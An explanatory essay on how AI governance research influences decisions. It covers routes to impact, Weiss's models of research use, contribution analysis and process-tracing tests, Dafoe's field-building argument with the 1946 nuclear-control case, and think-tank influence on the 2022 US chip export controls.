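# Theories of Impact for AI Governance Research

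## What a theory of impact is and how one is tested

AI governance research is the study of how people and institutions make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) and how they could make better ones. Those decisions include a company's choice to release or hold back a model, a legislature's choice of which developers to regulate, and an agreement between states to give up certain uses of AI. Lawyers, political scientists, economists and computer scientists do this research at universities, charities, think tanks, public institutes and AI companies. It covers both systems already on sale and strategy for long-term risks from systems that nobody has built yet. The political scientist Allan Dafoe defined the field similarly in *AI Governance* (2020) and added the question of which institutions would help people decide well.

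A theory of impact is a stated chain of causes leading from a piece of research to a better outcome. Researchers use these theories to choose projects, and funders use them to decide whom to fund. AI governance research depends on them because its results have little effect by themselves. An engineer can install a faster algorithm the day after reading about it, but a paper on licensing has no effect until somebody with authority acts on it. That person may never see the paper, or may have planned to act anyway.

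### Three kinds of research

Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorted the field's output into three kinds of work. The first aims to clarify the problem by identifying the facts that determine how hard advanced AI will be to govern, which Maas calls strategic parameters: what systems will be able to do and when, who will build and use them, and under what conditions intervention would work. One example is the "biological anchors" method of forecasting, in which researchers estimate how much computation it would take to train a model as large as the human brain, then project the falling price of computation to judge when a developer could afford such a training run.

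A second body of work identifies options by asking whose decisions matter most and what tools, which Maas calls "levers," those people hold. Studies of the supply chain for advanced chips are one example. Maas names ASML of the Netherlands as the only producer of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so a government able to restrict ASML's sales has a lever over everyone who needs the chips.

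Prescriptive work recommends actions, such as creating a licensing regime under which a company would need a permit for its most powerful models. In this third group, Maas includes advocacy, which is work to persuade officials or the public to adopt a policy. Many researchers prefer to keep advocacy separate from working out what the policy should be.

Kinds of research differ in how many steps separate them from a decision. A willing legislator can take up a draft licensing law directly, while a forecast has to change someone's view of the problem, and then their view of the options, before any rule changes. In 2023 Maas found more organised literature on the nature of the problem than on concrete proposals, so much of the field's work was then several steps from a decision.

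### The chain, link by link

This invented example has the parts of a theory of impact labeled in parentheses. A researcher asks how a thief would copy a trained AI model from the company that built it (the question). She concludes that most attempts would use staff accounts that have more access than the staff need (the finding). An official in a ministry that is drafting security rules for AI companies reads her paper (the reader). The ministry orders companies to restrict and log access to model files (the decision). Later, a foreign intelligence service tries to steal a dangerous model and fails (the outcome).

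Any step can fail. The official may be on leave in the week that counts, the ministry may already have settled on the rule, or the spies may come in through a supplier. If each of the four steps after the question succeeded half the time, one project in sixteen would get to the end, so a theory of impact has to name the steps its author is least sure of. It also has to allow for the finding being wrong, because a mistaken paper can get through every step as easily as a sound one, and its influence then does harm.

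Researchers tend to think more about their findings than about their readers. Clear writing helps readers, but recent studies put more weight on relationships with policymakers. Drawing on two case studies, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) argue in *Troubling translation*, an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, that researchers embed their work in AI governance through these relationships, and that translating results into plain language is not enough. For public policy in general, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) similarly recommends engaging early, building partnerships and staying in the conversation for years. Two case studies cannot show how often this holds, but they suggest looking for the link between a finding and its readers in records of meetings and contacts as well as in citations.

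### Five routes

A finding can reach a decision by several routes. The shortest is informing a decision, in which a researcher puts a finding or proposal in front of somebody who has a choice to make. For example, members of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gave British parliamentarians quick briefings at Evidence Week 2026 on how the country could secure access to frontier AI (Wymes, 2026, *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament*). The charity Sense about Science runs the event to bring researchers and politicians together. The briefings are evidence that the research reached parliamentarians, but not that any of them then voted or spoke differently.

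A programme can have impact by supplying people, who train there and later use that training in posts close to decisions. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of Dafoe's research group, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* that alumni went on that year to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models. Such a list shows where people went, but not whether they acted differently there from the candidates who would otherwise have had the jobs.

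Norms are shared expectations about proper conduct that actors follow without a legal duty. Researchers can shape them by describing a practice clearly enough that others can copy it and notice who has not. One example is the model card, a short standard document in which a developer reports how a model performs under different conditions and for different groups of people. Researchers designed the format, and developers adopted it before any legislature required it.

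Setting an agenda means getting officials, companies or other researchers to believe they must deal with an issue, whatever they then decide. Maas describes how a group tried in the mid-2000s to interest humanitarian disarmament organisations in "killer robots", weapons that choose their own targets. The group failed because the organisations thought the subject too speculative.

Changing public belief is the least direct of the five, because the researcher reaches voters, customers or journalists, who then press the people in charge. Fiction has sometimes done this better than scholarship. Maas cites work on how *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, helped motivate arms control.

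Other writers list different pathways. Maas reports that Ben Garfinkel, who later directed GovAI, counted three: becoming a decision-maker or somebody close to one, spreading good ideas that decision-makers pick up, and coming up with such ideas and making them credible. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, counted five, including supporting the communities that work on AI governance and improving the general conditions of government. Priorities also depend on what people value research for. Those who mainly value its answers (the product model) put informing decisions first, while those who mainly value the expertise and connections it leaves behind (the field-building model) lean towards supplying people.

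### Solving a set problem and changing how officials think

Scholars of social policy were debating the same thing in the 1970s. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), which AcaWiki summarizes with page references, the sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished seven senses in which people speak of "using" research. In one of them, the problem-solving model, officials and researchers agree on a goal and use a study to help choose how to reach it. The study may already exist, or the officials may commission it.

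Weiss thought research directly changed decisions far less often than researchers hoped. It takes what she called an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances": a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, an issue that depends at least partly on information, and officials who know what information they lack. The research must also fit the choices being considered, give a clear and well-supported answer, arrive while the officials are still deciding, make sense to them, and not conflict with strong political interests. She granted that studies occasionally do change decisions directly, though usually small and low-level ones.

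In Weiss's enlightenment model, research influences policy more slowly. Concepts and general findings spread through the informed public until officials think about an issue in terms that came from research, often without knowing the source, and no single study settles a decision. Conaway, a practitioner whose jobs have all involved bringing research and policy closer together, cites an earlier article by Weiss to argue that officials consult research mostly to understand a problem and less often to find a solution. Conaway thinks this conceptual use is probably far more common than direct use. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, similarly objected to a picture in which a lone decision-maker starts with a question, looks for evidence, appraises it and applies it.

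Informing a decision corresponds to Weiss's problem-solving model and depends on the same conditions. AI governance often fails to meet the first of them, since Maas lists disagreement between expert communities among the barriers to governing AI. Influencing agendas, norms and public belief is closer to her enlightenment model. Supplying trained people has no exact counterpart among her seven models. The closest is the interactive model, in which researchers pool what they know with journalists, planners, aides and interest groups. A trained person inside a ministry can take part in that exchange every day.

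Weiss warned against taking comfort in the slower process. Wrong generalisations spread the same way as sound ones, newsworthy results crowd out important ones, and a large enough literature contains something that advocates of almost any policy can cite.

Three of the remaining models matter for anyone who wants to test a claim of influence, because in each of them research appears beside a decision without having caused it. In the political model the sides have already hardened, and research serves as ammunition. In the tactical model an agency points to research to deflect criticism, or works with well-known scholars to raise its own prestige. The last model treats research as one intellectual pursuit among others, subject to the fashions of its time: a wave of public concern can move legislators to regulate and foundations to pay for studies of regulation, and the studies and the law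 then arrive together. (Her seventh model, in which basic research leads by itself to application, Weiss thought rare in the social sciences.)

### Why influence is hard to trace

Decisions about AI have many causes, which can include lobbying, elections, rival states, scandals and a dozen reports with overlapping advice. Maas's list of influences on the October 2023 US executive order on AI includes accounts that a *Mission: Impossible* film had deepened President Biden's worries about the technology. Nobody can measure how much the film contributed to the order, or how much a think tank did.

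Delay also makes a theory of impact harder to test. An evaluator who examined the killer-robots effort a few years after it began would have recorded no effect, but by 2023 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was on Maas's list of influential civil society groups. The early effort may have contributed to that influence, or later advances in robotics may have produced it on their own. Longer gaps allow more of these alternative explanations, and the enlightenment model predicts long gaps.

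Outsiders also cannot see much of the evidence. Ministries and companies keep their drafts and minutes private, and research is hardly more open. Maas estimated that his review captured at best about 70 per cent of the work on many of its questions, partly because a significant portion of important work never becomes public. A memorandum that an official requested in confidence may have had more effect than any published paper.

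The people who know most about whether research influenced a policy have reasons to slant their accounts. Researchers report to funders who want results, and they remember meetings that were followed by a policy change better than meetings that were not. A minister who wants the credit, or who fears being accused of capture by a lobby, will play down outside help. An agency that wants cover for an unpopular rule will exaggerate it, as in Weiss's tactical model. An official's thanks or silence is therefore only weak evidence of whether the research had an effect.

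### Attribution and contribution

Evaluators of aid and social programmes face these obstacles too, and they distinguish two claims that researchers often confuse. Attribution is how much of a result is due to the programme rather than other factors, and contribution is whether the programme was one of the causes. The best way to measure attribution is an experiment in which some places get the programme and others do not. This is impossible for a national law, because there is only one country, one year and one parliament. Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, proposed a substitute for such cases. The evaluator writes down the programme's theory of change, checks whether each step occurred, examines other influences that might explain the result, and then judges whether it is reasonable to say that the programme contributed.

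Mayne makes the weaker claim precise in a second brief, *Making causal claims*. According to BetterEvaluation's summary, the brief defines a contributory cause as a necessary part of a package of causes that were together sufficient for the result. Suppose the security rule in the invented case needed the researcher's paper, a worried minister and a free slot in the legislative calendar. The three together were enough, but the other two would not have been enough without the paper. The paper was therefore a contributory cause, though it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the rule it supplied.

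A paper can contribute in this sense without making a difference. If a security agency was about to send the ministry the same advice, the same rule would have come a few weeks later without the research. That outcome is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the research not been done. This is often the case on crowded subjects in AI governance, where several institutes urge similar measures in the same month.

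The evaluation scholar Michael Patton, quoted on the monitoring and evaluation website MandE News, fears that contribution is so weak a criterion that evaluators will almost never report that it was absent. In a field where most people know each other, someone can almost always find a connection between a paper and a policy. The remedy is to state in advance what evidence would lead one to drop the claim that the paper contributed.

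### Four tests

Process tracing, a method from political science, supplies such evidence. It tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the traces that each explanation should have left. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests for such traces, which differ in whether a claim must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to establish it. In the invented case, the claim is that the researcher's paper led the ministry to adopt the access rule, and one rival explanation is that the ministry copied the rule from banking regulators.

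Passing a **straw-in-the-wind** test is neither necessary nor sufficient for accepting the claim, so the evidence makes the claim only slightly more or less likely. In an invented example, the official who drafted the rule was in the audience when the researcher presented her paper.

A claim that fails a **hoop test** is rejected, but passing does not prove it. In an invented example, the claim that a paper influenced a ministry's rule passes only if the paper, or an early draft of it, reached the ministry before anyone there had written down the rule.

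Passing a **smoking-gun test** strongly supports the claim, while failing it weakens the claim only somewhat, because true claims often leave no such evidence. In an invented example, the ministry's text repeats a misprint that occurs only in the researcher's paper.

Passing a **doubly decisive** test confirms the claim and rules out its rivals, while failing it rules out the claim. In an invented example, the claim passes because full minutes record that the ministry had rejected any access rule, that the minister reversed course because of the paper, and that nobody had proposed a banking model.

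The logic behind the tests is that of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, as Andrew Bennett notes in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*. In the form that uses odds, it reads:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose we start out 25 per cent confident that the paper shaped the rule, which is odds of 1 to 3. Say the misprint had a 20 per cent chance of appearing if the paper did shape the rule and a 1 per cent chance if it did not. Finding the misprint then multiplies the odds by 20, to 20 to 3, and raises our confidence to 87 per cent. The table applies the same arithmetic to all four tests, and all the probabilities are invented.

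| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if the evidence turns up | Belief if a full search finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 60% | 40% | 33% | 18% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 39% | 3% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 87% | 21% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 97% | 2% |

The last column assumes that the investigator could have found the evidence if it existed. When a ministry seals its files, failing to find evidence means much less.

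Evaluators seldom find doubly decisive evidence, according to the BetterEvaluation guide to process tracing, so most have to combine weaker tests. Collier illustrates the procedure with "Silver Blaze", the Sherlock Holmes story about a racehorse trainer's death. Hoop tests eliminate two suspects, including the trainer himself, and several individually weak clues point to the third, the horse. Four independent straws of the strength shown in the table would raise confidence in a hypothesis from 25 to 63 per cent. In AI governance, independence is hard to establish, because an invitation to speak, a friendly citation and a warm quotation may all come from one friendship between a researcher and an official. In that case they should count as one straw.

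Collier warns that the four categories are a rough guide and that the same fact can serve as a different test under different assumptions. The date on the paper's cover looks like a hoop test, but it is only a straw-in-the-wind test if researchers circulate drafts months ahead. He also insists that researchers describe a phenomenon before they explain it. His example is Nina Tannenwald's study of the "nuclear taboo", the norm against using nuclear weapons. Before she could argue that the taboo had restrained American leaders, she had to show that people were horrified by nuclear weapons after 1945, how widely they felt this, and that it amounted to a taboo. Likewise, anyone who claims that research produced a norm among AI companies first has to show that the norm exists and how widely companies hold it.

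In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepted Sherry Zaks's correction that rival explanations can both be true. The ministry, for example, may have taken the idea of a rule from the banks and its details from the researcher's paper. Confirming or refuting the banks' influence would then do little to settle whether the paper had any.

### Three questions for each case

Whether the research reached the decision is the easiest of the three questions to answer, because drafts, citations, meeting records and copied wording can all provide evidence. Even conclusive evidence that it did may not answer the other two. The misprint proves that somebody at the ministry had the paper open while writing, but that person may have been looking for wording for a rule the minister had already approved.

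To judge whether a decision would have differed without a paper, it is useful to know what the ministry planned before the paper arrived, who else was offering the same advice, and what similar governments did without it. The difference may be in the timing or details of a rule. It is often easier to defend the claim that research brought a law forward by a year, or fixed one of its definitions, than the larger claim that it caused the law.

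Testing a theory of impact includes checking whether the decision changed the outcome. A rule can pass because of a paper and still change nothing if companies ignore it or were already doing what it requires, or if a later government repeals it. For the invented ministry, this check would require knowing how many companies had restricted access to their model files before the order, how many did so afterwards, and whether the thieves went to another supplier.

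## Research as a written answer or as training for later decisions

All the tests above start from a decision that somebody has already made. Much AI governance research concerns choices that nobody will face for years, such as how rival states might jointly control military AI, so researchers need another way to explain its purpose. Dafoe offered one in his 2020 essay. In his "asset-decision model", research creates assets that later help whoever has to make the important decisions. He had in mind decision-makers ranging from AI researchers and activists to chief executives, generals, diplomats and heads of state.

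### Assets and decisions

A researcher can write down some assets, such as a technical solution or a strategic insight. Dafoe also counts as assets a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, competent and well-motivated advisers, and the credibility, authority and connections that get people to listen to an expert.

Dafoe's 2018 research agenda also emphasizes preparation. He asked readers to suppose that a leading AI company expects to develop, within 6 to 24 months, superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion or AI research. Nobody would know which ability would come first, or how hard it would be to build such systems safely. Dafoe described the governance problem as preparing for that scenario and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI. He divided the work into what is technically possible, the politics among companies, governments and publics,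 and the institutions people would ideally create. He wanted those who build and use advanced AI to have the right incentives, training, time and support when the moment came.

### The 80 per cent estimate

The same essay introduced the contrast between the product model, which values research mainly for its answers, and the field-building model. Dafoe thinks the product model fits COVID-19 vaccine research well, since everyone knew in advance what a useful result would be. He thinks the model is popular partly because researchers have reasons to encourage it, as grant applications need a concrete story and academic careers depend heavily on publications.

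For the field-building model, Dafoe names five benefits that research can bring besides its answers:

- It brings people with diverse expertise to AI governance.
- It makes the researchers themselves more competent.
- It gives authority and prestige to people with thoughtful views on long-term risks.
- It enlarges the network and the field's capacity to take in newcomers.
- It screens, trains and places junior researchers.

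He estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. For its technical counterpart, AI safety research, he put the product's share higher, though still below half. He gave no data or method for either estimate, so both are one experienced researcher's personal judgement.

Such a share seems hard to measure, because a good paper and a trusted adviser can both contribute to one decision. The two kinds of value also come from the same work. Dafoe accepts that the best way to build a field may still be to insist on good papers. He compares this to government science grants, which officials award on the merits of the research but justify by the expertise and talent it leaves in the country.

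Taken at face value, though, Dafoe's estimate would change what funders do. A typical project whose paper no official ever reads has failed under the product model, but by his estimate it may keep four-fifths of its value. A funder who buys the same answer from a consultant with no further interest in AI would get only the remaining fifth.

Dafoe values the other assets so highly because of uncertainty. He predicts that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years in advance is almost guaranteed to fail, because the details of the situation will decide what works. He still thinks trying to write one is useful. He says that working on the problem taught him a great deal that he cannot easily put on paper but could apply when a particular case arose.

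He is also unsure what form advanced AI will take. It might be one superintelligent agent, a varied population of systems, or a general-purpose technology like electricity. The more likely the last two seem, the more kinds of expertise the field needs. He wanted the field to resemble a metropolis, with dense links to computer science, social science and policymaking.

How far his argument holds depends on how many different situations might arise and how likely decision-makers are to consult a trained expert, and he estimates neither. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good advice improves a decision by 10 points. A blueprint written years ahead suits one in twenty of the possible situations, and officials are certain to read it, so its average gain is half a point. An adviser can adapt to half of the situations but has only a one in ten chance of being consulted, so her average gain is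 also half a point. A higher chance of being consulted would favour the adviser, and a narrower range of situations would favour the blueprint.

### The attempt to control nuclear weapons

Dafoe's main example is the attempt in 1945 and 1946 to put nuclear weapons under international control. In 1913 the novelist H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs and sketched their consequences for world politics. Dafoe credits him with helping others, including the physicist Leo Szilard, foresee a catastrophic arms race and the need for global control. Szilard's foresight also led him to support building the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a historical study that concentrates on 1944 to 1951, reports that he lobbied the US government in 1939 to start its own bomb programme.

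Scientists argued for international control of atomic weapons before the United States had a working bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged each of them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open negotiations. Bohr believed he had made an impact on Roosevelt, but the president mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. In September the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years.

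The most detailed American proposal came from a committee that the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, appointed on 7 January 1946. Its chairman, Dean Acheson, sent him the results on 17 March with a covering letter describing the committee's task (Acheson (1946)). A board of consultants had done most of the drafting. Its central figure was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Most of the other members knew little about atomic energy, so he taught them how it worked and then took the lead in writing.

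The Acheson-Lilienthal Report rested on the view that inspectors alone could not stop states from secretly making bombs. Its consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, wanted a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own all raw materials for nuclear fuel and carry out every activity with a military use. States could keep research and power stations that ran on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed would be hard to turn into weapons. The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that no state would gain a great advantage if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end of a staged transition.

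President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, and gave him power to shape it. Baruch demanded swift punishment for violators, with no veto for the permanent members of the Security Council. He also asked for a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, before the Americans disclosed anything comparable, and left more of the mining and refining to private companies. Dafoe writes that Baruch distorted the plan. But according to *international control*, a history page from the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), enforcement was his one major change and he accepted the rest largely as his own.

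Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban under which states would destroy their bombs within three months and the veto would remain. When the commission voted in December, ten members supported the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to a news report of the vote in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the plan would go next to the Security Council, where observers expected the Soviet Union to argue that removing the veto violated the UN Charter.

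The council never resolved the dispute. Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that the commission admitted deadlock in its May 1948 report and that the talks stopped in November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

### Expertise and the failure of control

Dafoe concludes that the world needs experts on a wide range of global issues who are trusted by those in power and ready to adapt what they know to the negotiation in front of them. The study by Zaidi and Dafoe, which appeared six months after the essay, allows a partial check of this conclusion. The check is not independent, since Dafoe co-wrote the study. The study also relies mostly on American history because historians have written less about the Soviet side.

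Much of the study supports him. Zaidi and Dafoe hold that nobody could have drawn up the Acheson-Lilienthal plan without a scientist. Scientists also made better forecasts than General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, who thought the Soviet Union lacked the high-grade uranium to build a bomb quickly. Bush, Conant and Szilard disagreed with him, but secrecy rules stifled the debate. Those rules kept even the armed forces uninformed. In January 1946 military planners called for 196 atomic bombs, counting reserves, but at the end of the year the United States had about seven.

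Lack of preparation also did harm. Secretary of War Henry Stimson thought the United States could trade atomic information for liberal reforms inside the Soviet Union, and the memorandum he presented in September 1945 was so unclear that some colleagues thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Officials who had spent a few years on the problem would probably have avoided both mistakes.

Other parts of the history count against relying on experts. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wrongly based their plan on denaturing, which they needed to separate peaceful uses from military ones but which does not work. Other scientists criticised the idea soon after the report came out, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the consultants could plausibly have foreseen the problem. American scientists also spent far more effort in 1946 on keeping the domestic atomic programme in civilian hands than on analysing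 the plans for international control.

Truman trusted few of the experts. He called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after their first private meeting and kept him away from policymaking. He picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and Baruch appointed friends and associates who knew little about atomic matters. The case fits Dafoe's requirement of access to power, but it also suggests that a field can build up knowledge for years and still lose its access after one bad meeting.

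Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes pushed towards it at once. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where to strike. Many American officials expected their country's monopoly to last for years and saw no need to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have brought agreement.

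They can imagine success only if the Soviet Union had been content with junior status, the two powers had been at military parity, or policymakers had been radically more worried about an arms race. Researchers could more plausibly help with the third, since Dafoe's list of assets includes a shared perception of risk. Wu, who wrote decades before Dafoe, doubted that greater worry would have been enough. She observed that people dimly perceived the dynamics of an arms race from the start, and that it is not clear whether awareness would have prevented one. She also listed excessive reliance on a technical plan and a lack of attention to Soviet requirements among the features of the American approach. That criticism fits Dafoe's wish for a wider range of experts, because the negotiators needed people who understood the Soviet government as well as physics.

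The failure shows that expertise was not enough, but Dafoe never claimed it would be. Expertise may still have made a difference, since we cannot know what would have happened in 1946 without Oppenheimer. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the episode is close to a single observation, and advise readers to study the moments within it more than its outcome.

One of those moments supports the product model. By the time Baruch took over, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had become public, and according to OSTI its terms limited his options. Its authors had little influence over him, yet he kept most of what they had written, so in this instance the written report mattered more than access to him. Oppenheimer's knowledge came from building the bomb, and nobody had trained him in how to govern it. The case therefore shows the value of having competent people available, but is weaker evidence on whether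 funding governance research years ahead is the way to produce them.

### Whether the model can fail

Even a paper that nobody reads, or that turns out to be wrong, almost always leaves its author with more knowledge and contacts, so a defender of the field-building model can describe nearly every project as a success. The model also sets no deadline for results, so if no decision has benefited after ten years, the defender can say that the important one may still be coming.

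As with claims of contribution, the remedy is to commit in advance to the skills a programme should create, the decisions those skills should help with, and a date. An evaluator could then ask whether the same people would have learned as much elsewhere. This works better for a programme than for a single paper, because one person's career depends heavily on luck.

The model is less empty than it first appears because it also allows for harm. Dafoe notes that Groves used his monopoly on nuclear information to persuade American decision-makers that their lead would last. Groves had authority, connections and access to power, and he was wrong. Such prestige helps only when its holder has sound judgement. A field that grants authority faster than it checks its findings could therefore do damage, so field-building cannot replace checking whether answers are correct.

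Another objection is that placing most of the value in people and connections suits institutions that depend on grants. A research centre can show new fellows and a larger network every year, but it can rarely show a changed law. Dafoe directed such a centre when he made his estimate, and in his introduction to the *GovAI Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe, 2018) he thanked the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute for their funding. The theory also makes it easier to overlook other uses of the money, such as advocacy, which some writers argue is scarcer than research.

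An argument is not false because of who makes it, and researchers also have incentives to argue the opposite. Dafoe says that grant applications push researchers to exaggerate the value of specific results, and he still wants good papers. These points answer the suggestion of bad faith, but they are not evidence for the 80 per cent figure, so anyone who uses it to divide a budget is relying on the judgement of an interested party.

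According to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*, the failed 1946 proposal established the basic tenets of the modern nuclear nonproliferation regime. If so, the scientists achieved more than the United Nations votes suggest. But the later regime could have inherited the ideas from the published plans as easily as from the people who wrote them, so the example does not distinguish between the two models.

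### When the written answer matters more

Dafoe qualifies his claim in a footnote, saying the product model becomes more appropriate as a problem comes into focus, becomes urgent and needs a written solution. His extreme case is drafting a constitution for an important new institution, and even there he expects the experts' unwritten knowledge to be critical. He was also estimating the value of supporting research in 2020, so his estimate may not hold for 2026.

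In the invented example above, urgency can favor the blueprint. Suppose events have reduced the possible situations from twenty to two. A blueprint that suits one of them brings an average gain of 5 points. The adviser, even if she can adapt to both, brings an average of only 1 point if her chance of being in the room is still one in ten.

Some AI legislation of 2025 meets Dafoe's condition. The European Union's AI Act imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models from August 2025, and companies needed a code of practice that explained how to comply. Independent experts wrote the code and published it that July, after three earlier drafts. In September 2025 California's governor signed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, which link a model's dangerous abilities to safeguards, and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

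For laws like these, officials have to settle narrow questions by a deadline, such as which models the law covers, what a company must disclose and how many days it has to report. A researcher who answers one of these questions in draft wording gives them text they can use immediately. The European drafters still relied on what they had learned in earlier work, as one would expect from Dafoe's footnote.

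Incidents meet the condition less often, because they can make a problem urgent without making it clear. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to automate much of a spying campaign. Governments could not simply look up an answer in a paper, because they first had to establish what had happened and which remedy, if any, would have stopped it. In the days after such news, officials are likely to call people they already know, which favours the field-building model.

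One such incident in the nuclear case came in February 1946, when reports of Soviet atomic spies in North America increased support for secrecy and military control. The scientists who favoured international control were unprepared and, Zaidi and Dafoe find, never responded effectively. They had a detailed plan almost ready, but it did not help them deal with a spy scandal.

Dafoe illustrated his argument with the international control of AI, which is still far from meeting his condition. States have not settled what they would limit, who would take part or how they would check compliance. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against copying the 1946 plans for controlling nuclear technology. Private companies develop most AI, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology, and progress in AI is harder to detect from outside than a nuclear test.

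## The 2022 chip export controls and the researchers who entered government

Progress in AI may be hard to see from outside, but the chips used to train it are physical goods from a few suppliers, and governments can restrict their sale. The United States did so on 7 October 2022, when it began requiring a licence, which officials would normally refuse, to sell the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China. The rules also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology, and cut off much of the equipment, parts and expert help that Chinese companies needed to make advanced chips themselves.

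Some accounts trace these rules to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that opened at Georgetown University in 2019. According to these accounts, CSET's researchers identified the parts of the chip supply chain that China could not replace. Three of the centre's staff then reportedly took White House posts in 2021 and used what they knew to help design the controls, which slowed China's development of dangerous AI. If these accounts are correct, they support the field-building model, because CSET's reports mattered partly as training for the people who wrote them.

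### What CSET's researchers recommended

In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), the CSET researcher Saif Khan identified photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, as the main choke-point in China's supply of AI chips. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential ones. American rules already required export licences for such machines, but officials often granted them. Khan suggested that officials could instead deny licences by default, as they did for many companies on the government's restricted list, including the Chinese telecoms maker Huawei. The drawbacks he listed were lost sales, companies moving abroad to escape the controls, and Chinese retaliation.

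His colleague Carrick Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, compared controls on software, data, chips and equipment, and judged equipment the best target. He thought AI chips were "not yet a promising target", because a country that could still buy the equipment would respond by making its own chips. His example was the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. When American controls stopped Intel from supplying its Xeon processors, the builders switched to a Chinese design, and the machine ranked as the world's fastest for two years.

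In April 2020, Khan and Flynn estimated in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that equipment controls would reduce China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent or, with more weight on advanced chips, from 3 to 0.2 per cent. They wanted the United States and its allies to keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial use, so that Chinese factories would not gain those customers.

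Khan gave the fullest version in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (January 2021), which put the options in order. Khan argued that governments should first try to slow China's building of chip factories. If that worked, they could use China's dependence on imports to deny chips to the military, human-rights violators and supercomputing centres. If it failed, they could restrict chip design software instead.

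Khan offered four cut-offs for equipment, based on the "node" of the chips it could make, a label in nanometres (nm) that gets smaller as chips become more advanced. The strictest cut-off was 45 nm. A 16 nm cut-off would cost equipment makers much less, since he projected Chinese demand in that range at $1.1 billion for 2021, against $9.6 billion at 45 nm. He wanted the producing countries to act together, and warned that broad controls on chips themselves could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry. In *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*, CSET later reduced the programme to two recommendations, which were to bar exports of the equipment and to target chip controls at harmful uses.

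### From Georgetown to the White House

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had earlier run the research-funding agency of the American intelligence services. He held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Khan joined the National Security Council staff in April 2021 as director for technology and national security. Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had hired and who had directed CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI, entered the administration at about the same time as Matheny. The news site Semafor later called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the attempt to restrict chip exports.

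Matheny and Khan had also argued for controls in public. Matheny asked a House committee in September 2020 for allied restrictions on chipmaking equipment, and Khan made a similar case to senators in March 2021. The claim that CSET influenced the rules therefore passes a hoop test, since its staff had put the ideas in writing and held posts close to the decision well before October 2022. Matheny left about four months before the announcement, so any influence he had came through earlier preparation or the people he brought in.

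### How the rules compare with the advice

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, summarised the measures in a press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), and gave its reasons in the legal text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). This table compares the measures with CSET's advice.

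| Issue | CSET's advice by January 2021 | Rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for Chinese-owned chip factories | Presume denial | Presume denial |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Could exempt existing ones, under conditions | Decide case by case |
| Cut-off for logic chips, which do calculations | 45, 28 or 16 nm, with 5 nm as a fallback | 16 or 14 nm and below |
| AI chips for civilian buyers | Broadly permit | Presume denial above a performance threshold |
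| Chips that foreign factories make with American tools | Control narrowly, if allies will not cooperate | Control broadly |
| Allies | Act together | Act alone, after consulting them |

The rules match CSET's position on equipment but not on chips. The match at 16 nm is only weak evidence of CSET's influence, because manufacturers switch to a different transistor structure at about that point, and any informed official might have chosen the same threshold.

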